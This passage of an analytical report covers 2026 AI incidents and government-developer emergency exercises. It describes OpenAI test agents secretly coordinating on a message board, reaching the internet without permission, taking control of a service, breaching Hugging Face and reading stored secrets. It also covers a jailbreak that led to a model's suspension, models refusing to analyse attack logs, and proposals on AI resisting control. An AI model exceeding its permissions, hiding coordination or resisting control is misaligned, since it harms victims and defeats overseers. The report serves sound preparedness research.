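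OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service that hosted the board. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, reported a flaw to the software's maker, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had internet access again on 8 July.

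By then at least two groups of employees had seen the message board. OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the meaning of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". As with DHS in Cyber Storm II, the information reached the organisation but apparently not its decision-makers. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff on 27 June could have stopped the test themselves, or whom they were advising.

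Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The June decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because the people on call saw odd behaviour in a test designed to provoke hacking. The July decision is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that an intruder had controlled an internal system for days.

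Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. The two companies were in touch several days before they realised that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence by 20 July. If they already had it when OpenAI first contacted them, asking OpenAI about the server might have revealed the connection then.

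A monitoring tool raised another alert at 12.03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the test at 17.37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores. OpenAI does not state when someone first read the alert, or who ordered the stop and when, so the delay cannot be divided into time spent reaching people and time spent deciding.

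On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. Tom's Hardware counts ten days before OpenAI told Hugging Face. By OpenAI's dates it was nine days from the first intrusion, and for almost all of that time OpenAI did not know its agents were involved.

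Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack, it shut down the last version it reports, which it had identified only after the others. The process took this long even though these were internal models with no paying customers to cut off.

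According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's responders asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed them. A developer could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance how a victim can get a less restricted model in an emergency.

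OpenAI now plans to define which model behaviours staff must escalate, how they should do so and which teams must respond. It also wants to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. These rules would address the June failure fairly directly, since on-call staff would no longer have to judge for themselves whether a message board between agents was serious. The plan sets no time limits for these decisions and does not list telling a government among them.

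### When governments learned of the attack

Hugging Face told the authorities first. Its disclosure of 16 July already mentioned a report to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face therefore reported the attack at most five days after it began. But it could not name the attacker, so the police had no reason to contact OpenAI.

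It is less clear when OpenAI told anyone in government. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported that a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had been briefed. The official's statement leaves open who briefed him and whether it happened before OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. The same week, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, but it declined to comment. The White House's cyber office and OpenAI had not answered similar questions.

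In its account of the initial response, OpenAI names the security company CrowdStrike, two research organisations, Hugging Face and the software maker, but no government agency. It may have contacted one without mentioning it. It is also unknown whether or when OpenAI told any government outside the United States.

OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to independently review how the models had behaved, not whom the company had called. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, concerns the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration".

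Members of Congress have pressed OpenAI for more information. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar called the company's answers of 31 August insufficient and complained that it had not released its logs. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called the decision to continue testing "reckless" and asked for internal records and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Those records may show when OpenAI first told an official.

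### The Australian Medicare portal

Another incident involving OpenAI was the access on 18 June 2026 to the Australian government's online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. At a hearing in October, OpenAI admitted that its response was "not good enough".

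The 84 days include two delays. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to become aware of the access, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay. People at the company already knew about the access when the second delay began, so shortening that one needs a rule about whom to tell and how soon.

The second delay is the more serious failure of notification. OpenAI told the victim of the Hugging Face attack within a day of tracing it. In the Medicare case it waited at least ten days, although the victim was a government and the company had spent July and August dealing with the consequences of a similar problem. If the European code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied and run from the day OpenAI became aware, the company would have missed it even on the dates most favourable to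 it.

An agency that learns of an intrusion after 84 days can still check its records and warn the people affected, but it can no longer cut off access while the intrusion is happening. The delay therefore prevented the Australian government from making any decisions during the incident. A fast duty desk at either end of the call would not have helped until someone decided to make it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

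In June the US government made a developer withdraw a model, a kind of emergency order that CISA's exercises had not practised. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026).

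The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team had raised the problem with the White House. It is unclear whether Amazon asked for a suspension, or when it first told the government or Anthropic about the problem. Lutnick signed the order, but it is also unclear who else in the administration took part in the decision.

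Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, or 2.21 p.m. in San Francisco. By 10.36 p.m. Washington time, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) was reporting that both models were down. The company had read the order, decided to obey it and withdrawn the models within five and a quarter hours, which is quick for a product with so many users. But the letter came during office hours on a working day, so the incident does not show whether officials could have reached Anthropic at night.

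The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. As in the naval base example, officials ordered something that the company could not carry out as written, and a short conversation with its engineers beforehand would have revealed this. The ban on foreign employees may also have kept some engineers from working on the repair.

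Anthropic disputed that there was an emergency. It complained that the letter did not explain the concern in detail and that the government had described the technique only verbally (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The company later tested the examples in Amazon's report and said that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product and preparing to sell shares to the public, so its assessment needs outside confirmation. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, but it is not known whether Lutnick consulted the center's researchers first.

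There is a reasonable case for the government too. Training and testing a filter against the technique took about two weeks, and an official who believed a model was dangerous could not safely wait that long. A short suspension while experts checked the report would have been defensible. But officials and the company took 18 days to agree that Fable 5 could return.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An executive order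 of 2 June had made government vetting of new models voluntary, so a company might not have expected to need approval.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company itself promises to investigate significant jailbreaks and notify officials "quickly", but sets no deadline. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which would give researchers something like a duty contact.

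With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easy it is for others to find.

Anthropic says it will begin countermeasures in the worst cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity. A shared severity scale could have shortened the argument in June, when the two sides disagreed about whether the flaw was serious enough to justify a withdrawal. The scale will shorten future arguments only if the government accepts it, and the proposal does not yet specify which score would justify withdrawing a model.

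Developers objected to the government's decisions and to how it made them. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI had to wait for permission to begin a limited release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies were asking the administration for a written procedure to replace case-by-case decisions.

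### What the incidents show about speed

The table lists the times that can be reconstructed. Where the record gives only a start and an end, the figure is the longest the step can have taken. The "before the call" column shows the time from the start of the attack or access to the first notification.

| Step | Before the call | Contact time | Decision time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
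| Hugging Face tells law enforcement | At most 5 days | | | |
| OpenAI warns Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day | | |
| OpenAI stops the hacking test | | | At most 5 h 34 min | At most about 30 hours |
| OpenAI shuts down the research models | | | | At most 9 days, including the decision |
| OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 days | | | |
| US government suspends Fable 5 | | | | At most 5 h 15 min |
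| US government lets Fable 5 return | | | 18 days, including repairs | About 1 day |

The contact column is almost empty because no company or government has published when a caller first rang and when someone able to act answered. The government's decision time for the suspension of Fable 5 is also missing, because the date it received Amazon's report is not public. If the researchers found the flaw after the launch, the government took at most three days to decide.

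The long delays came before anyone made contact or after the urgent step was over. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a developer can withdraw a widely used model within hours once it has a clear order. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the company could switch off its own service and had not released the weights.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed a Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A separate bipartisan bill from six members would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits. Such an audit might identify a weak test environment before AI agents find it.

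The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September it unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. AI chief executives signed the accord, which President Trump has called "morally binding", implying that it is not legally binding.

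Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

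Its leaders divided up the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The President's science advisers will write a report on AI risks to infrastructure and biosecurity and on the control of models.

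Michael's reporting system is the part most relevant to the summer's failures. If it sets a deadline and gives companies one place to report, it could prevent another delay like the one in the Medicare case, at least where the victim is American. But companies can report only what they have noticed. Like CISA's Playbook, the system would also do little to help officials who need a company to act, as they did in June.

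The force's leaders also warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The warning is still somewhat credible because the Commerce Department used existing powers in June to take a commercial model off the market in an afternoon.

The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, and the force has not yet announced a result. None of the tasks it set in October is a crisis exercise, and neither the accord nor the force appears to require AI companies to take part in one.

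## What the exercises have in common and whether they predict performance

The table compares the main exercise programmes, using only what their organisers and participants have made public.

| Exercise | Organiser | Real decision-makers present | Legal power behind the decisions | Notice given | Times published | Independent follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm | CISA, formerly DHS | Some; deputies or simulated decisions replaced others | Agencies coordinate, with no orders to companies | Months, plus training sessions | Almost none | GAO, after the first exercise |
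| Quantum Dawn | SIFMA | Market committee in 2013; mixed since | SIFMA recommends; exchanges and firms decide | Scheduled | None | None public |
| SIMEX | British authorities and industry | Senior staff of firms and authorities | Supervisors' powers, though industry guidance is voluntary | Scheduled, with reminders of the plans in 2022 | One, for a public statement | None public |
| GridEx | NERC | Chief executives and senior officials, in the tabletop | Binding orders once the President declares an emergency | Scheduled | No response times | None public |
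| AI tabletops, 2024 | CISA | Mostly specialists | None; cooperation is voluntary | By invitation | None | None public |
| "Day After" games | RAND | Few; many players are analysts | None; players advise a fictional President | By invitation | None | None public |

Players in every series know the date in advance, so none of the exercises shows how long it takes to reach people who are not expecting a call. Organisers almost never publish response times. They usually publish recommendations, but outsiders can seldom check whether anyone carried them out. The findings are similar across industries. Players are unsure whom to call and who leads, and they hesitate to share sensitive information.

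The exercises differ mainly in who can make a decision and whether anyone has to obey it. GridEx brings together executives and officials who would handle a binding order, but the control rooms that would carry it out play separately. RAND's players face harder choices about AI, such as whether to shut down machines that may be out of control, but most have no authority to make those choices. None of these series has combined real decision-makers, legal authority, an unannounced start and published times.

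Reports on real emergencies list many of the same problems. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, reviewed 91 reports on how US organisations, mostly state and local health agencies, handled the 2009 flu pandemic and three hurricanes. Thirty-two of the reports described a total of 179 problems in running an emergency operations centre, and confusion over roles was the most common, at 23 per cent. Agencies' most frequent complaint about information sharing was difficulty reaching outside partners. One agency's staff had no complete list of the healthcare providers they needed to inform, and another agency used its slow everyday procedure to approve public statements during the emergency.

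These figures count complaints rather than measure delays, and they come from agencies describing their own work. Still, they suggest that an outdated contact list found in an exercise is the kind of fault that matters in a real emergency. It is harder to say whether an organisation that does well in an exercise will also do well in an emergency.

### What researchers have measured

The most direct way to test whether exercises predict performance would be to score many organisations in an exercise, wait for a real emergency and see whether the high scorers performed better. This is difficult because large emergencies are rare and differ from each other, so researchers, most of them in health care, have usually measured something easier.

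Skryabina led a 2017 scoping review of health emergency exercises, which covered 86 studies according to Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*. Participants commonly said they felt better prepared and understood their roles better, and organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies reported on long-term effects, including how people later responded to a real emergency.

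*Preparing medical first responders for crises* (Baetzner, Wespi and colleagues, 2022), a stricter review, reached a similar conclusion. It included only studies that compared trained people with a control group or tested the same people before and after training. Of the 55 it found, 14 were randomised trials and 35 had no comparison group. Most used knowledge tests or asked people to rate themselves. In some, observers timed or scored participants in a simulated disaster, for example on how accurately they sorted casualties by urgency. Baetzner and colleagues considered this the closest available measure of behaviour in a real disaster. But these studies mostly tested individual skills, and a service whose paramedics sort casualties well may still be unable to reach the hospital.

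Few studies look at whole organisations. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* covers 62 studies of training and exercises, only four of which assessed how well a system performed. In another study, a real outbreak began just after the training period, although the study was not designed to measure system performance. The professionals involved said they managed the outbreak well because they had got to know each other during the training. This supports CISA's view that established relationships help, but nobody compared the team with one whose members had not met.

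Some evidence of the same kind comes from larger emergencies. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Countries that choose to exercise together may already cooperate well, so the exercises might not account for all of the improvement.

Some reviewers are more enthusiastic about exercises than these studies justify. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and calls exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but also recommends more rigorous evaluation. Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* that researchers have paid little systematic attention to whether full-scale exercises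 develop knowledge and skills.

Exercises may still help, and a useful effect could easily go unnoticed because hardly anyone measures it. But an organisation cannot treat a good exercise as proof that it is ready. OpenAI, for example, took part in CISA's first AI tabletop exercise two years before its late report to the Australian government, although the exercise set no reporting deadline and so would have been a poor predictor of late reporting.

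### The Manchester Arena bombing

The best-documented case in which exercises helped is the hospitals' response to the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and left 116 needing medical treatment. Health workers in the area had taken part in two exercises two months earlier. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a simulated bomb and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both exercises tested a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

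The plan was still unfinished when the bomb went off, but health services used it that night. One responder interviewed for *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) said ambulance controllers did not have to ring each hospital to ask if it could take ten patients, because the hospitals already knew they would. Another said they would not have chosen to use the plan without the confidence they had gained from the Socrates exercise. Staff had also fixed some simple problems with the blood supply after the exercise.

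Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. Of the 28 who had taken part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa said the same of it. This suggests that practising the work in real time was more useful than discussing it, although the groups were small and eight people had attended both.

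However, the survey found no clear difference in performance between exercise participants and other respondents. Participants gave their own response an average score of 4.06, against 3.94 for the others, a gap that could easily be chance. The two groups' scores for their organisations' command and coordination were almost identical. Experienced colleagues may have helped those who missed the exercises, which would have narrowed the gap. Participants did feel significantly better prepared by their training.

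Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The survey relied on volunteers who rated themselves, and most of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped test the plan in both exercises. The account of the casualty plan is more convincing than the ratings because it identifies a step that responders no longer had to take.

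Other emergency services performed much worse. The public inquiry into the bombing found that an exercise in May 2016, Winchester Accord, had shown that the police duty officer could become overloaded and that other services could then struggle to get through. Both problems recurred after the bombing. The first fire crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. Hospitals had put the lessons of their exercises into a plan within weeks, but the police had still not fixed the problem with the duty officer a year after Winchester Accord.

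### Warnings that came true

Winchester Accord was not unusual. Official inquiries have described several larger exercises that found a serious weakness before a disaster exposed it.

In July 2004 FEMA brought emergency officials from 50 organisations to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to spend five days planning for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They expected to have to rescue people from the water, gather them on dry ground and take them to shelters by bus. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. A select committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2006 that officials had not fully implemented the lessons of Pam.

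According to a Senate committee, FEMA's director promised Louisiana 500 buses on Monday 29 August 2005, the day Katrina struck. FEMA did not instruct the Department of Transportation to send them until early on Wednesday, and they did not arrive in large numbers until Thursday. The director was in Louisiana when he made the promise, so the state had no trouble contacting FEMA. The longest identifiable delay was the day and a half or so between his promise and the order. The Hurricane Pam exercise could not have measured this delay because it was mainly a planning workshop, in which nobody had to order real buses.

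In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of Britain's response to a flu pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, with weaknesses including a shortage of social care capacity. It listed 22 detailed lessons, of which the government had fully addressed only eight by June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the National Audit Office. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

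Completing the list would not have solved every problem. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic by concentrating on flu. Cygnus correctly showed that hospitals and care homes would struggle, but it gave officials little reason to consider how to stop a different virus from spreading.

The US Department of Health and Human Services held a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, in 2019. In the main part, that August, federal agencies and twelve states responded to a fictional flu virus from China. The department's after-action report found that participants were unclear about the roles of different federal agencies and that protective equipment would run short. Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020. By March the White House had put FEMA in charge of federal operations in place of the health department, and two years later GAO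 still listed unclear roles among the department's persistent failings. Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus, because the US government had only five months to correct the problems, while the British government had more than three years.

These exercises were fairly good at predicting what would go wrong. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a weakness that appears when everyone is prepared and at their desks will probably also appear in a real emergency. But the cases are a biased sample, because inquiries look for missed warnings after a disaster, and nobody investigates an exercise whose warnings led to repairs or never mattered.

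Learning from an exercise depends on someone checking whether the problems it exposed were fixed, and there is little public evidence that this happens. Brennan and Abimbola (2024), in *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, searched a World Health Organization website for reviews of health emergencies that had a comparable follow-up report, and found three.

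CISA has at least tried to find out what happens after its exercises. It commissioned a team led by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to interview organisations about which recommendations they had carried out, how quickly, and what had stopped them from carrying out the rest. The interview guide has no question about whether the organisation has since handled a real incident better.

### Objections to exercises

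Critics argue that scripts keep players from facing the decisions they would find hardest. *Emergency planning and management in health care* warns that exercises tend to rehearse "well-anticipated events that run to plan" and to overlook combinations of events that would upset the plan's assumptions. SIFMA, for example, designed the simulated attacks in its 2013 exercise to force the markets to close, and its 2025 scenario apparently settled in advance when to disconnect the infected clearing house.

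Organisers need some control, or hundreds of players in different places would end up dealing with different emergencies. But they can leave the hardest decision open and prepare a continuation of the scenario for each possible choice. This takes more work, and it helps only if the people who would make that decision in a real emergency take part. The objection hardly matters when the exercise has a simpler aim, such as checking whether a duty desk answers.

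Organisers also have an interest in calling their own exercise a success. Of the 15 studies in the review by Chambers and colleagues, ten evaluated a single exercise, and several drew their lessons partly from the reflections of the people who developed it. Only two studies reported enough to satisfy every item on the reviewers' quality checklist. The researchers' own role was one of the poorly reported items.

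Outside evaluators only partly solve the problem of organisations assessing their own exercises. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* describes a 2023 exercise at Yoseftal Hospital in Israel. The evaluators were independent of the hospital but affiliated with the national health department, which had run the exercise. They could probably be frank about the hospital's mistakes, but might have found it harder to criticise the scenario. An auditor such as GAO, which neither designs exercises nor takes part in them, is better placed to judge both.

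Some failures also never reach the public. The British government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, four years after the exercise and several months after a newspaper had obtained a copy. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* lists liability and political reactions among the barriers to useful reviews of real emergencies, and the same worries apply to exercises.

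Confidentiality encourages people to attend and speak candidly, but that justifies withholding only names and sensitive details. Organisers could still publish how many duty desks failed to answer in time and how many later passed a second test. They could also give an auditor the full report.

Exercises may also create false confidence. In one study reviewed by Baetzner and colleagues, 26 trainee emergency medical technicians took part in a realistic disaster scenario and a debriefing. Afterwards they rated their knowledge more highly and felt more confident about responding to a building collapse, but they did no better on a knowledge test. The group was small and a written test may miss practical skills, but the result is a good reason to distrust surveys of how prepared people feel.

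Organisers often rely on participant surveys. After the pandemic exercise described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency. In the Asian, Middle Eastern and African exercises covered by *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants rated the exercises lowest on identifying key gaps. An exercise that makes people feel ready without finding their weaknesses could do harm if it persuades a government to postpone improvements.

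Confidence is sometimes justified, though. Health workers in Manchester used an unfinished plan partly because they had seen it work. Exercises can also reduce confidence, as Cygnus should have done. The risk of false confidence is greatest when organisers measure only how participants feel. Organisers can reduce it by setting a standard that participants might fail to meet.

### Proposals for shared criteria

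Two articles published in late 2026 propose ways to make exercises easier to measure. Kathy Hsu sets out a plan for joint exercises between agencies and infrastructure operators in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026). She starts from a new FBI strategy that aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. A faster warning is of little use if the company receiving it cannot act, so she proposes these steps:

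1. The partners choose one essential service and a realistic threat to it.
2. They agree in advance what they should detect, what would contain the attack, what evidence they may share and what counts as success.
3. During the exercise they record how long decisions take, whether the attack stops and how the response affects the service.
4. They give someone responsibility for correcting each delay or missing piece of information.
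5. They repeat the relevant test to see whether the correction worked.

In Hsu's example, a security team detects an attacker using stolen credentials, but its analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account. One team might count the detection as a success, while another would count the exercise as a failure because nobody stopped the attacker.

Repeating the test matters most because it would show whether the corrections sped up anyone's response, which the 2008 audit of Cyber Storm could not show.

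Hsu has a commercial interest in part of her proposal. Her article recommends "adversarial exposure validation", a method of checking defences against simulated attacks, and she is head of federal operations at AttackIQ, which sells software for it. The US defence department has chosen AttackIQ's product as its platform for this work. Her case for the method therefore warrants more scepticism than her advice to time decisions and retest repairs, which an organisation can follow without specialist software.

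The other article, West and Gologorsky's *Train as you fight* (2026), recommends testing the same skills in comparable exercises over time. In its invented example, an analyst completes a technical lab with 50 per cent accuracy in four hours, then a comparable one 24 days later with 75 per cent accuracy in three hours. Training companies sell labs like these and benefit when customers' scores rise, so the labs need to be different enough that analysts cannot improve just by remembering the answers. The scores are also weak evidence of how an analyst's employer works with a government agency. West and Gologorsky also suggest using exercises to check whether staff recall lists are up to date, which is more relevant to that.

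Health researchers tried shared criteria well before these proposals. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* describes two full-scale exercises of a major aircraft accident, held in 2008 and 2010 with the same setup. Evaluators with the same training used prepared forms to score participants at the scene, at the hospital and at the regional command centre. They also recorded indicators of poor outcomes for the simulated patients. The score for command at the scene and in the ambulance services rose from 3 points to 15.

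The two exercises show that organisers can collect comparable scores even when many services take part, but not that a higher score means a better response to a real crash. To find that out, organisations would have to record the same measures in real incidents. Major disasters are too rare to provide many comparisons, but companies and agencies could use smaller incidents, which are much more common, to check whether the partners who answered quickly in an exercise also do so in a real incident.

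## What an exercise between governments and AI developers would need to practise

Four proposals published since July 2025 cover more of an emergency response than CISA's Playbook, which is mainly about sharing information. Two concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, and two cover a wider range of emergencies.

### What the proposals ask for

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the broadest proposal in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the worst few. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this fails for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. They prefer a method from defence planning, in which planners collect very different scenarios and list what a government would need to be able to do in each. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024),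 an earlier study of the US federal government, focused on just three scenarios.

Each capability on the list pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. Raters judge whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. In a pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, and none of those 12 had a substitute. When each capability was paired with each loss-of-control scenario, the government needed the capability and could not improvise it in 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks.

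These numbers are weak evidence, because the team did the rating itself, covered only 13 of its 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. But the pilot illustrates a real danger that a government with most of the necessary capabilities may still be unable to respond.

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to verify what developers tell them, compel companies to act, and receive and act on reports. They suggest starting by naming a lead body for each kind of crisis and checking which working relationships governments already have with developers, their customers and allied regulators. Both steps would take few resources.

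The other proposals would require more of developers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear rules for escalating an incident, regular exercises to test them, and quick, flexible containment measures. It found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also recommends that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.

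Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for exercises that clarify who has the authority to make decisions, and for separate playbooks for developers, their customers and regulators. They drew their priorities from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether such interests had influenced the recommendations. Irregular's commercial interest bears more directly on the paper's calls for more audits than on its call for exercises.

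*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends that once an AI system is out of control, responders first contain it, then remove the threat, and only then restore service. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as AI agents setting off a runaway chain of transactions, from an AI deliberately resisting control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt share trading in a crash. For an AI that resists, he recommends increasingly severe measures that officials authorise one at a time.

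Gekker and colleagues put more weight on giving people clear authority to take disruptive action. An automatic cut-off works without waiting for someone to be contacted and make a decision, but a false alarm may cut off customers. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting software suspend a single suspicious account and leaving any measure that affects other customers to a person.

The proposals also differ on how far a government can rely on developers. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much more regulation, only developers are likely to stop a resisting AI before the response has to extend beyond a single data centre. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that a company with duties to its shareholders can bear the cost of acting alone, so they want the state to be able to compel it to act. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 supports both views, since only Anthropic could withdraw the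 model quickly and it did so only after an order.

Definitions of loss of control differ. Gruetzemacher counts only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses three grades based on severity and persistence, rising from "deviation" to "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. But a plan for loss of control might never take effect if a criminal used an obedient model to attack hospitals, because the model would still be under someone's control. Governments and developers would do better to base the trigger on the harm and investigate the cause while they respond.

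### What is different about restricting a model

An order to close a market is fairly simple, but a developer has many ways to restrict a model. Gekker and colleagues list several:

- revoke a customer's access to the model
- limit what AI agents can do, for instance by stopping them from running code
- stop customers from fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own data
- return to an earlier version known to be safe
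- isolate the servers that run the model.

Players need to practise choosing between measures such as blocking accounts and returning to an earlier version of the model. Blocking accounts achieves little if attackers can open new ones within minutes, and returning to an earlier version doesn't help if that version can assist with the same attack. A request form modelled on the templates for grid orders could list the available measures, so that officials don't ask for something the company cannot do.

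A hospital might depend on the model to sort test results, or a utility to plan repairs. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders should use a containment measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would cause. This is sensible, but a developer can apply the rule only if it knows who depends on the model. It may not know about a hospital that bought its software from another company. Gruetzemacher also wants a faulty circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default, which could be dangerous for a hospital with no manual alternative.

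Cloud hosts and resellers may have to act as well. Gekker and colleagues recommend more use of confidential computing, in which special hardware hides the model and its data even from the company that owns the machines. This protects the model from theft but makes emergencies harder to investigate. They acknowledge that it is uncertain how responders would work without looking inside the protected area.

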